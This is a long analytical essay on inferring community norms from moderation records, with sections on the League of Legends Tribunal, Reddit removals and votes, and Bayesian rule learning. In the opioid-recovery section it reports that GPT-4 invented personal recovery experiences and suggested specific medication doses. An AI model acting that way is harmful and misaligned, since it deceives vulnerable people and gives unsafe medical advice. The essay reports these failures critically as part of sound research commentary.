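Kou and Nardi interviewed 37 players, one of whom had judged over 1,200 cases. They conclude that players and the company, Riot, governed the game together. This seems right, but Riot had far more power. It chose the categories, decided what evidence reviewers saw and set the penalties. It could also punish people for other reasons. When one player complained about a suspension, a Riot employee reviewed the account's history and closed it permanently, citing insults and links to pornography. Another player had been abusive only in the chat before and after matches, believing nobody could see it, but the same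 employee found the messages and upheld the ban. Someone who had seen only the case file might have misunderstood the reason for the punishment.

### Predicting the verdicts

In April 2013, Blackburn and Kwak collected every available case from North America, Western Europe and South Korea, for a total of 1.46 million cases and nearly 11 million reports. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether reviewers would punish or pardon the accused.

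The paper mentions 534 features, but the groups it describes add up to 452: 364 on performance, such as kills, deaths and gold, 28 on the reports, and 60 on the chat. The program measured the tone of the chat by averaging the pleasantness ratings of its words, using a list of 1,034 English words that people had rated from 1 to 9.

The table reports AUC scores. For the first task, the AUC is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen punished case as more likely to end in punishment than a randomly chosen pardoned one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

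| What the program had to identify | Performance only | Reports only | Chat only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punished or pardoned | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Overwhelming vote to pardon | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Overwhelming vote to punish | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Blackburn and Kwak summarise the first result by saying that their model separates guilty from innocent behaviour about 80 percent of the time. This figure is an AUC, not an accuracy. Reviewers punished 81 percent of the accused in North America, so a program that always predicted punishment would have been 81 percent accurate there without learning anything, but its AUC would have been only 0.5. Their model's higher AUC shows that it did learn to tell cases apart.

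The model did best on clear cases. Training on cases with overwhelming majorities also gave the best predictions for divided cases, while training on ordinary majorities gave much worse results, so a learner should probably begin with cases where reviewers agreed. Divided cases may be hard to predict partly because there is no settled custom to learn. When a vote is nearly even, another group of reviewers might have reached the opposite verdict.

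The best predictors were the tone of the accused's messages, how many teammates had reported them for verbal abuse, and how many messages they had sent. The difference in tone was tiny, with punished players averaging 5.73 on the nine-point scale and pardoned players 5.78. Sending many messages is not an offence, but people who quarrel tend to send a lot. An AI agent that learned these patterns might avoid punishment by saying very little, without understanding what players objected to. Blackburn and Kwak note that abusive players could switch to sarcastic praise, which a word list would score as friendly.

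When Blackburn and Kwak applied the North American model to Western Europe, it predicted verdicts less well overall but identified overwhelming pardons about as well as it had in North America. They did not report a test on South Korea, where the English word list was useless.

Reviewers in the three regions did judge differently. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, used the same data and found that reviewers pardoned 17 percent of reports of abusive language in South Korea, 14 percent in North America and 10 percent in Western Europe. South Korean reviewers were harsher, however, on players who deliberately helped the other team, voting overwhelmingly to punish in 48 percent of these cases, compared with 27 percent in North America and 24 percent in Western Europe.

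Kwak and colleagues attribute this to a stronger emphasis on group success in South Korea, but they did not measure reviewers' values. The South Korean Tribunal also opened 18 months after the others, so its cases may have differed. Whatever the reason, an agent that learned from one region's verdicts could misjudge how seriously players elsewhere take an insult.

### What a verdict adds to watching play

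Someone who watches a match and sees an insult go unanswered can't tell whether the other players accept it. A verdict is more informative because it attaches a judgement to a record of what happened. Pardons are especially useful because they show that most reviewers did not think the reported conduct deserved punishment, and people rarely say that an act is permitted.

Kou and Nardi describe a forum member who used the verdicts this way, downloading many cases and counting particular words. Reviewers punished 62 percent of the accused who had never typed "noob", about 75 percent of those who had typed it one to eight times, and about 85 percent of those who had typed it more than eight times. The word seemed to count against people, but reviewers pardoned many who had used it and punished many others for something else.

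The verdicts came without reasons, and each covered up to five matches, so players had to ask which message or act had decided the case. One punished player posted a reform card under the title "Am I toxic?", and others pointed out that the player had blamed teammates and sent angry messages in capital letters. The player thanked them and promised to try to change. A file, a verdict and an explanation together are much better evidence than a ban alone.

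Reviewers could see the reports, so their verdicts were not independent of the accusations. Players with more reports in a match were more likely to be punished. This may be because worse behaviour led to more reports, but reviewers may also have trusted an accusation more when several people made it.

### Which acts reached the reviewers

The Tribunal judged only players with hundreds of reports, so its records contain very little about people who offended once or never. Reports for lack of skill, refusing to communicate or leaving a match never reached the reviewers. Players cared about leaving and debated it on the forums. One thought it understandable to leave when a team was already down to three players against five, while another accepted only emergencies and connection problems. The archive contains no verdicts on leaving, but a learner would be wrong to take that as permission.

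Reporting also depended on more than what the accused had done. Kwak and colleagues found an average of 1.8 reports per reported match, and a median of one, although at least four other players could usually have seen the offence. Most reports came from teammates, but offensive names were an exception. Both teams could see the names equally well, yet in 23,966 matches only opponents reported them, and in 16,339 only teammates did. This suggests that people were more forgiving towards their own side.

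Accused players had usually lost the match. Those reported for intentional feeding or helping the enemy had won less than 15 percent of the time. Such behaviour causes defeats, but losing players may also look for somebody to blame. Reviewers were less likely to pardon accused players who had lost, although Kwak and colleagues had expected the opposite, on the theory that many of these reports were unfair. This does not rule out unfair reports, because reviewers saw the score and may have been influenced by it.

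The odds that opponents would report a player for feeding or helping them were 16 times higher when the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams could see. Kwak and colleagues infer that asking for help overcomes bystanders' reluctance to act. But especially blatant offences may have prompted both the request and the reports, so asking probably has a smaller effect than this figure suggests.

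Some of the volunteer reviewers may have signed up because they liked punishing people. One player wrote that it felt good to click "punish" on people who kept calling their team noobs. Riot at first paid reviewers in-game currency worth about two US cents for each vote that agreed with the majority, but later dropped the payment.

Reviewers could also see an accuracy score and a "justice rating". *When Code Governs Community* (Kou and Gui, 2017) reports that the Tribunal counted a vote as correct if it matched the majority. Reviewers punished between 81 and 86 percent of the accused in the three regions, so a reviewer who always voted to punish could expect a score above 80 percent without reading the files. The rating also encouraged reviewers to guess how others would vote. Such guesses are useful evidence of what players expect from one another, but they can make players' own opinions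 look more uniform than they are.

A Riot designer said in 2013 that the company's staff agreed with about 80 percent of the Tribunal's decisions and were less lenient than the Tribunal. Blackburn and Kwak treat this as a sign that their program could match the reviewers. But if the compared cases were typical, staff who wanted to punish every accused player would also have agreed with at least 80 percent of the verdicts.

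The high share of guilty verdicts is to be expected for players with hundreds of reports against them, but it limits what a program can learn. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how other players typically behaved. The data could therefore help a program distinguish punished from pardoned players among the heavily accused, but not offenders from everybody else. If Riot had used such a program on ordinary matches, it might have flagged many players who were behaving normally.

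### After the Tribunal

Riot shut down the Tribunal in spring 2014, calling the shutdown temporary maintenance, and replaced it with an automated system that punished players within hours. The new system learned partly from the Tribunal's old verdicts, so it could keep enforcing customs that players had since abandoned, or miss new ones such as the expectation about team roles.

Kou and Gui examined 159 forum threads posted after the change, and in 117 of them players asked for the old system back. They found the threads by searching for "Tribunal", so the sample probably favours players who missed it. The objections were still specific. Players said that the software could not understand context, that nobody knew how it reached its decisions, and that someone who stayed silent in chat could ruin matches without being punished.

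Research on the problem has continued since Blackburn and Kwak's early classifier, including *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025). Current language models can read a whole conversation instead of averaging the pleasantness of its words, but that would not correct for how cases reached the reviewers, and players still report for mixed reasons. Yin, Shen and Xiao surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19 for *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026). Players reported others partly for revenge and partly to improve the community, and often doubted that reporting would achieve either. If players who doubt the system stop using it, as seems likely, more offences will go unreported and look acceptable.

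Recent figures on penalties have similar limits. *Riot Penalizes 296,416 Accounts for Rank Manipulation* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Riot had banned or suspended that many accounts in League of Legends and its shooting game VALORANT since late 2025 for manipulating competitive rankings. The total shows that Riot enforces this rule, but not how many offenders escaped or how much other players minded.

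Some penalties may also be mistakes. *Graczy LoL Classic zaczęły dopadać absurdalne bany, a moderacja nie widzi problemu*, an article on the Polish gaming site GRYOnline.pl, reports that many testers of a new mode called League Classic received bans although they had done nothing wrong, and that people blamed faulty security systems. A newcomer who assumed that every ban was deserved might have inferred a rule that did not exist.

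## Reddit: inferring rules from removed comments and from votes

When a moderator removes a comment on Reddit, other readers see only a placeholder, so a newcomer can guess that somebody broke a rule but can't see how. Researchers have studied removed comments by saving copies before moderators reach them. They have also studied votes, since any user can vote a comment up or down and Reddit displays the resulting score. Both records cover far more communities than Myers or Jagannath could observe, but a newcomer could draw quite different lessons from each.

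### How researchers recovered 2.8 million removed comments

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected comments from May 2016 to March 2017 in three steps:

1. A program saved public comments from across Reddit as soon as people posted them.
2. After 24 hours, it looked up each comment again. Reddit marks a comment as "removed" if a moderator took it down and as "deleted" if its author did, so the program could tell the two apart.
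3. For every comment that a moderator had removed, the program retrieved the original text from its own saved copy.

This produced 4.6 million removed comments. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded about a million replies to other removed comments, because moderators often remove a comment and all the replies below it together. They also discarded warnings posted by AutoModerator, a bot that many subreddits use to remove comments containing particular words. Of the rest, they kept the 2.8 million from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

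They then trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed) and recall (the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged).

Next, they ran all 100 classifiers on each of the 2.8 million comments to predict which other subreddits would have removed it. Subreddits with similar predictions formed six groups, and four subreddits did not fit into any group. Another program took the comments that each group would remove and sorted them by topic. Three researchers read ten comments from each topic and described the norm that the comments seemed to break.

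| Where moderators enforced the norm | Norms found | Examples of what they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everywhere ("macro") | 8 | Racist and homophobic abuse; personal attacks; criticism of moderators |
| In a group of subreddits ("meso") | 21 | Jokes, in a strict group that includes r/science; comments that only say thanks, in a group that includes r/explainlikeimfive; personal anecdotes, in a group of mostly gaming subreddits |
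| In one subreddit ("micro") | 15 | Theories from high-school science, in r/askscience; arguing with the author of a post, in r/creepyPMs; links to Wikipedia as evidence, in r/AskReddit |

The norm against thanks would surprise most polite newcomers. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that a comment containing only thanks is useful to the person who receives it but clutter for everyone else. They also point out that most of the norms they found were not in the subreddits' written rules; r/AskReddit, for example, had no written rule against citing Wikipedia.

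Following a site-wide norm can still require knowing the particular subreddit. Moderators in nearly every subreddit removed some opinions about Donald Trump, but whether they removed support or criticism varied. An AI agent that learned what to avoid saying in one political forum could get into trouble by applying the same lesson in another.

The three levels are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Four of the 15 norms for single subreddits, including those against thanks and Wikipedia links, are also on the list for groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some subreddits explicitly permit comments that break site-wide norms, such as vulgar or sexual ones. The number of site-wide norms does not seem to depend much on the exact threshold. Chandrasekharan and colleagues required 96 of the 100 classifiers to agree, while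 *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) required 85 and also found eight norms.

A more serious problem is that these norms come from predictions. When the classifier for a gaming subreddit flagged a comment from a political one, nobody could check what the gaming moderators would have done. Some of the results therefore look doubtful. One group of 43 subreddits supposedly prohibits "excessive hedging", and the example is a comment telling somebody that they may have misread another person. Moderators could have removed it because it was part of a quarrel, but the researchers could not see the rest of the conversation. For 32 of the 100 topics, they could not identify any norm.

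The method also misses what Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms, which nobody has broken. If no one has ever posted a spoiler in a subreddit about a television series, its classifier has no removed spoilers to learn from, even if every member would be furious to see one. These norms are often unwritten too, so a newcomer could read the rules and study every removal without learning them.

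### Scoring phrases in each subreddit

A norm such as "no personal attacks" doesn't specify what counts as an attack in a particular forum. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim and colleagues looked for more specific criteria in the same removed comments. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier that can also score a short phrase by itself.

During training, the program cuts each comment into two pieces at random, for example separating "a stupid" from the rest of "You asked a stupid question". It gives each piece two numbers, one for removal and one for keeping, adds up each kind across the two pieces, and converts the totals into a probability of removal. Because it learns to rate pieces separately, it can later score a phrase on its own. If the phrase gets r for removal and k for keeping, its score is eʳ/(eʳ + eᵏ), which lies between 0 and 1.

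The scores differ widely between subreddits. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, compared with an average of 0.56, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies. Mild swearing such as "holy shit" scored 0.84 in r/history but 0.51 in r/politics.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well different programs could predict removals in 97 subreddits, including BERT, a small language model that researchers can train for a particular task. The table includes AUC, the measure used in the Tribunal study, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

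| Program | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the subreddit's own removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on 60 subreddits together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, also given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, told nothing about the subreddit | 0.56 | 0.59 |

With or without the rules, ChatGPT's F1 scores were barely better than the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every comment. Moderators had removed half of the comments in the balanced samples, so such a program would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. ChatGPT's AUC shows, however, that it could distinguish some removed comments from the rest.

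Surprisingly, the rules did not help. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations: most violations are insults, spam and the like, which ChatGPT already recognises as bad, and it is often unclear from the official text how moderators apply the more specific rules. Both are plausible, especially since leaders sometimes copy rules from other communities. But some of the drop may come from a change in the question. The researchers asked whether moderators would delete the comment (the rule in use) when ChatGPT had only the name, but whether the text prohibited the comment (the rule in form) when it had the rules.

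In some subreddits, the rules helped ChatGPT much more than they did on average. Its F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball, a forum about a game in which people pick real athletes for imaginary teams, and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games, a forum about video games. The classifiers trained on past removals still did much better, scoring 0.82 and 0.85, so Kim and colleagues looked for what the moderators of those two subreddits were doing that the rules did not explain.

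In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "thinking about starting" and "should I use" predicted removal. People use these phrases to ask for advice about their own team, and a written rule bans separate threads about one person's team or league. But the data do not show which thread a comment appeared in, so a learner could conclude that asking for such advice is banned everywhere, when members might only have to ask in the right place.

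In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies predicted that a comment would be removed. Many of the comments Kim and colleagues read criticised game companies, and moderators may have thought this criticism added nothing to the discussion. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" were also unusually strong predictors, which the researchers take as a sign that the moderators are strict about staying on topic.

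Timing is another possible explanation for the game titles. The removed comments span ten months, but the comments that stayed up all come from October and November 2016. If people talked about a game mainly in early 2017, its title would appear mostly among the removed comments, and the classifier could associate the title with removal even if it wasn't the reason moderators removed them.

### Harmless mentions of moderators

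The word "mod", short for moderator, is the clearest example of a misleading pattern. Criticising moderators was among the eight site-wide violations in the 2018 study. To test whether their classifiers recognised criticism or just the word, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a mod without blaming anyone. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments.

Kim and colleagues then checked real comments. In 16 percent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90 percent of the comments containing "mod", and in 34 percent they had removed more than 80 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that many communities may tolerate hardly any discussion of moderators.

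These rates are probably much too high, because they seem to come from the balanced samples. Kim and colleagues say that moderators typically remove about 5 percent of comments on Reddit, or one for every 19 that stay up, but the samples contain equal numbers of each. Suppose a sample has 100 comments that mention a mod, of which moderators removed 90 and kept 10. To represent the whole subreddit, the 10 should count as 190. The real removal rate would then be 90 out of 280, or about 32 percent. By the same calculation, a rate of 80 percent in the sample corresponds to a real rate of about 17 percent. Comments that mention a mod would still be removed more often than ordinary comments, but most would stay up.

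An AI agent that relied on these classifiers might never mention the moderators, even to a confused newcomer in a forum where members should ask a moderator when they are unsure about a rule.

The data's age is another reason for caution. The removals date from 2016 and 2017. Three of the original 100 subreddits had disappeared by the time Kim and colleagues ran their tests, and moderators of the others may have changed their minds about place names or swearing.

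### When moderators disagree

All these studies treat a removal as the community's judgment, but moderators sometimes overrule each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million decisions from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. In about one in seven cases, moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. These disputes were more common over trolling, which depends on the author's intent, than over spam.

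Almost half of the disputed cases involved a bot. When a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, the human had nearly always restored what the bot had removed. A learner who saw only the bot's action would therefore mistake a crude word filter for a community norm. When two humans disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues describe this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, although 51 days is little extra experience.

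Moderators also seldom explain themselves in the logs. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. Almost 40 percent had entered the log because moderators were reviewing the whole thread, which may have had nothing to do with what the comment said. Most of the 24 subreddits discuss politics or other controversial subjects, and Alipour and colleagues chose ones with many disputes, so moderators elsewhere may agree more often.

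Language models were also worse at predicting the final decision in disputed cases than in undisputed ones, much as Blackburn and Kwak's program was with split votes in the Tribunal.

Newer models still apply written rules poorly. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests models on PluRule, a collection of Reddit comments. The task is to decide whether a comment breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Always answering that no rule was broken would score 50 percent. Given all of a subreddit's rules, one model, Jev-compact, scored 48 or 54 percent, depending on the set-up, and another, Laya, scored 36 or 37 percent.

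A shorter list of rules, retrieved for each comment, raised Jev-compact's better score to 58 percent. But the model improved only on comments that broke no rules, where its accuracy rose from 63 to 88 percent, while the share of violations for which it identified the right rule fell from 44 percent with the full list to 29 percent. Examples of past decisions from the same subreddit also helped, especially in subreddits that had many of them, though Laya benefited much less. Larger models may do better, but the results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' view that past decisions can teach a model things the rules leave out.

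### Learning from what people upvote

Removals show only what moderators reject. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used votes to study what members of 13 subreddits like. It started from Jackson's 1966 return potential model, which plots other people's approval against some quality of behaviour, such as formality. The highest point on the curve, called the point of maximum return, marks the degree of formality that the group likes best.

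Drawing this curve from ordinary comments is hard because a formal comment may also be better informed or arrive earlier in the discussion. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each comment at five levels of formality while keeping its content. One classifier scored each version's formality, and another, trained on the subreddit's votes, predicted its popularity. In the paper's example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5.

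They did the same for humour, politeness, sarcasm, supportiveness and length. The best comment for r/askscience was serious and very supportive, while supportiveness mattered less in its parody, r/shittyaskscience. Users also adapted their writing to the community. People who posted in both r/wallstreetbets, known for crude language, and r/stocks wrote more formally and politely in r/stocks. This is a reason for caution about studies that treat two communities as culturally similar because they share members.

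Park and colleagues also measured separately how strongly a community felt about a kind of behaviour and how much its members agreed about it. Norms tended to change more where feelings were strong and agreement was low, but the two measures explained at most 28 percent of the variation in later change. The dispute over the deliberately lost EVE Online final, which led to new tournament rules, would fit this pattern.

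However, nobody voted on the rewritten comments. The curves depend on a program that picked the more popular of two real comments 74 percent of the time. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that approval is only one dimension of a norm.

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, used a simpler method to study more communities. They collected 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5 percent for their subreddit. They asked GPT-4o, a language model, for up to three qualities that explained each comment's popularity, and grouped the answers into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Humour appeared in every subreddit in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Being relatable was almost as widespread, while values such as resilience or inclusivity appeared in only a few subreddits.

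Two people checked the model's labels on 160 comments and found that 77 percent of the labels fitted. This shows that the comments usually had the qualities the model named, but not that people upvoted them for that reason. The researchers did not use the model to label unpopular comments, which may have contained jokes just as often.

A separate test compared popular and unpopular comments, using older programs that measure politeness, agreement and support. In most of the subreddits with a clear result, comments that scored higher on these measures were less likely to be popular. GPT-4o also refused to name any good quality for 135 of the popular comments, most often because they contained offensive language. An AI agent that assumed every community rewards politeness would misjudge many of them.

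A later study, *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models need examples to predict what a community will like. The study had several models predict which of 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits were popular. A small model trained on each subreddit's votes had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the best language model given only instructions and the preceding comment. Without special prompting, the language models missed over 80 percent of the popular comments.

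The instructions may partly explain that last figure. The researchers asked whether a comment was in the top 5 percent, but half of the comments in the test were, so a model that applied that threshold literally would probably answer no most of the time. The evidence for local differences is also weaker than the paper suggests, because the same small model reached 0.73 when the researchers trained it on all 15 subreddits together. It seems to have learned mostly what Reddit users like in general.

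### Why a popular comment can still break a rule

Removals and votes from the same subreddit can suggest opposite rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that moderators of r/science and similar forums removed jokes. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, studying nearly the same months of 2016 and 2017, found humour among the popular comments of every subreddit they studied, including r/science. A newcomer who imitated the most popular comments would therefore learn to make jokes, which studying the removals would teach them to avoid.

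Both findings can be true, because readers may enjoy jokes that moderators consider a distraction. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues also excluded every comment that moderators had removed, so they saw only jokes that moderators had left up. That makes sense in a study of what people value, but the data therefore contain almost no examples of what is forbidden.

A low score is not evidence of a violation either. In *VASTU*, "low" comments are those below the 70th percentile, so they are most of what people write. Nearly all are ordinary remarks that few people voted on. On the Minecraft server, everybody might admire a player who harvests a neighbour's wheat, replants it and adds a fence, but that doesn't mean a player who leaves the field alone has done anything wrong. Someone who learned only from admiration would know that the fence was popular, but not whether taking the wheat was acceptable.

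I therefore think votes are best read as a measure of what people like, and removals as a measure of what is prohibited. Heavy downvoting is closer to a sanction because it shows active disapproval, but people also downvote comments that are wrong or boring. The published score doesn't help much because it is upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment with a hundred of each has the same score as one with no votes.

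Removals have a different weakness as evidence of custom, because only a few moderators make them. When moderators remove criticism of themselves, the removal shows what they will not allow, but ordinary members may think the criticism fair. A comment staying up is also weak evidence, because moderators never see some of the comments in their subreddit, whereas a pardon in the Tribunal shows that somebody considered the case.

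### AI-written replies in opioid-recovery forums

The difference matters when people use votes to decide how an AI system should behave. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*. The subreddits had 42 written rules, and the researchers sorted those that applied to written replies into six categories, such as respecting anonymity and not promoting a business.

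To find unwritten norms, the researchers chose 50 posts whose replies had very different scores. Two coders compared the highest- and lowest-scoring reply to each post and noted what might explain the difference, and an expert reviewed their conclusions. Popular replies tended to be hopeful, come from people who described their own recovery, and use the community's slang. Unpopular replies were often discouraging or told people to quit without medication. The researchers also added norms from 61 earlier articles.

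They then had GPT-4 answer 17,341 requests for help posted between 2018 and 2021. Another language model judged whether each answer followed each norm. The table gives the main results for norms that came from written rules or votes.

| Expectation | Evidence for it | Replies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't promote a business | Written rules | 99% |
| Don't encourage buying or sharing drugs | Written rules | 96% |
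| Respect anonymity | Written rules | 94% |
| Don't overload people with information | Votes | 85% |
| Use the community's slang | Votes | 80% |
| Acknowledge people's feelings and struggles | Votes | 75% |
| Combat stigma | Both | 71% |
| Don't prescribe doses or treatment | Both | 65% |
| Offer hope | Votes | 60% |
| Give the kind of support the person needs | Both | 60% |
| Show relevant expertise | Votes | 35% |
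| Share first-hand experience | Votes | 30% |
| Cite sources | Votes | 5% |

GPT-4 did best on three written rules. Mittal and colleagues suggest that such rules were probably in its training data, and recommend writing down more of the unwritten norms. But these three are also easy for a language model to follow, because it has no clinic to advertise or drugs to sell. GPT-4 did much worse on the written rule against prescribing treatment, which over a third of its replies broke. Some replies suggested specific doses to people without having their medical history.

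A high percentage can include replies that follow a norm in insulting or risky ways. GPT-4 followed the norm of using slang partly by calling people "addicts", which members sometimes do jokingly among themselves but which can be insulting from an outsider. It followed the norm of acknowledging feelings when it told someone that wanting to stop their medication was "completely valid", without mentioning the risks. Clinical experts who reviewed 50 of the exchanges thought a good supporter would have asked why the person wanted to stop.

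In the worst cases, GPT-4 invented first-hand experience. It wrote to one person that it had been through quitting the same medication, and to another that its own starting dose had been too high. The judging model counted such inventions as meeting the norm. It also counted some harmless phrases, such as "I completely understand your frustration", so the true share of invented experiences is probably below 30 percent.

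Members presumably upvote stories of recovery because they believe them, so the norm applies only to people who have such a story. Nobody needed to state this condition when every reply came from a human. An AI agent can respect the norm by putting the person who posted in touch with members who have been through the same thing. GPT-4 pointed people towards others with similar experiences or supportive communities in 39 percent of its replies, but the experts found that some of these referrals gave no names or links.

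## How a rule can be inferred from behaviour: models and a worked example

A newcomer who watches the wheat field for a few evenings might see ten harvests and one rebuke. With three possible rules and a few assumed numbers, simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much this should change the newcomer's beliefs about which rule applies. Researchers have also built computer agents that learn rules in simulated worlds. The designer of a simulation can choose the rules that its agents follow and then count a learner's mistakes, which isn't possible in a subreddit because nobody can look up its true customs.

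### Bayes' rule at the wheat field

Suppose the members of the server hold one of three customs about other people's wheat:

- F: harvesting is forbidden.
- R: harvesting is fine if the harvester replants.
- A: harvesting is always fine.

Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. Multiply the probability it had beforehand by the probability of seeing that evidence if it were true, then divide by a number that makes the results for all the hypotheses add up to 1. In symbols,

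P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H) is called the prior and P(H | E) the posterior. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all three hypotheses.

The newcomer has no reason to favour any of the three hypotheses, so each has a prior of 1/3. Ten players then harvest and replant, and nobody rebukes them. If the enforcement rate is 0.1, each harvest would escape a rebuke under F with probability 0.9, and all ten would escape with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Under R and A the players did nothing wrong, so the probability that nobody rebukes them is 1. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability of F is 0.35 / (0.35 + 1 + 1), or about 0.15.

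If members rebuke only one violation in 50, the same lack of rebukes is much weaker evidence against F. The probability that all ten harvests would go unrebuked under F is then 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, and the probability of F falls only to about 0.29. To bring it below 0.05, the newcomer would need to see 22 unrebuked harvests at the higher enforcement rate and 112 at the lower one.

R and A stay exactly tied, because everyone replanted. Another thousand harvests of the same kind would not separate them.

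Suppose an eleventh player harvests and leaves the soil bare, and somebody rebukes them. Under F and R this was a violation, so the probability of a rebuke is 0.1. Under A nobody should object, but people are sometimes rude for unrelated reasons, so let the probability be 0.005. Multiplying these probabilities by the earlier numbers gives 0.035 for F, 0.1 for R and 0.005 for A, and dividing each by their total gives the posteriors in the table. The last three columns repeat the calculation for an enforcement rate of 0.02.

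| Evidence so far | F (rate 0.1) | R | A | F (rate 0.02) | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ten replanted harvests, no rebuke | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Then one rebuke for not replanting | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The rebuke makes F more likely than it was, but not relative to R. Both rules predicted it equally well, so both gain from A's loss. Only a rebuke to somebody who had replanted would favour F over R. At the lower enforcement rate, the newcomer ends up with R at just under a half, because a genuine sanction is then only four times as likely as a stray one, instead of 20 times. (Strictly, players who replant might also get a stray rebuke, but allowing for this changes the figures by only about 0.01.)

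### When the harvests are evidence too

The calculation assumes that players harvest equally often whichever custom is in force. This is unlikely, since people usually take less of what they are not supposed to take. If they harvest half as often under F, each unrebuked harvest multiplies F's share by 0.45 instead of 0.9. After ten such harvests, F has a probability of about 0.0002, so the newcomer could practically rule out a ban without ever seeing a sanction.

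This conclusion is much too strong if the ten players are friends who copy one another, because their harvests are then closer to one observation than to ten. The conclusion also depends on how well people obey rules. In Tibia, for example, bots were common even though other players campaigned against them.

The tie between R and A also assumes that players replant equally often under both. If everyone replants under R but only 80 percent do under A, ten replanted harvests in a row are about nine times as likely under R. But players who replant their own fields all day may replant anywhere out of habit, and then the tie remains. The bare soil one player left would be slight evidence for A, because fewer people would leave it bare under R, and the rebuke would have to outweigh that evidence.

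### Inferring rules from what agents give up

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents a learner that uses this kind of evidence. The simulated world has apples to eat, a river that needs cleaning, marked territories, and agents with roles such as farmer and cleaner. Its norms include prohibitions, such as a ban on entering someone else's territory to take apples, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty.

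The learner considers 68 possible norms. For each one, it predicts what a self-interested agent obeying that norm would probably do, compares this with what the agents actually do, and updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule. An agent that walks around an apple in a neighbour's territory gives up a reward, which it is more likely to do if a norm forbids taking the apple. No agent punishes another in these experiments, so the learner relies entirely on compliant behaviour.

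In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that practised five norms. It accepted a norm once the norm's probability reached 0.95. After 300 time steps, it had accepted an average of 83 percent of the norms the others practised. Earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms the learner had accepted were real. These averages suggest it had accepted about four real norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents practised a single norm, more than 90 percent of the norms the learner accepted were false.

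One of the two main reasons Oldenburg and Tan found for the false norms was that the learner mistook some regularities of the world for rules, just as one might take a habit for a norm. For example, it concluded that agents must not move while the river is more than 55 percent dirty, when the cleaner had never let it get that dirty.

The learner also accepted several overlapping versions of one rule, such as duties to clean the river at 30 and at 40 percent dirt. To keep the computation manageable, it judged each candidate as if no other norm existed, so evidence that one version fully explained still counted in favour of the others. This cannot happen in the wheat field example, where F, R and A compete for the same total probability. Some of the nine false norms are therefore harmless near-duplicates, but an agent that believed in the ban on moving would stand still for no reason.

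The learner made the opposite mistake with one obligation, that farmers pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. After 300 steps the learner still gave the norm a probability of only about 0.4, apparently because it treated failed payments as evidence that there was no duty to pay. A newcomer to a guild could make the same mistake about a rule that everyone accepts but few manage to follow, such as turning up on time.

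Learning was fast in large part because of the conditions Oldenburg and Tan set. The list of 68 candidates contained all the true norms, the learner saw everything the other agents did and knew what they wanted, and the experienced agents knew the norms and tried to follow them. On a real server, a newcomer would first have to think of "replant" as a possible rule, and might not know who was hungry.

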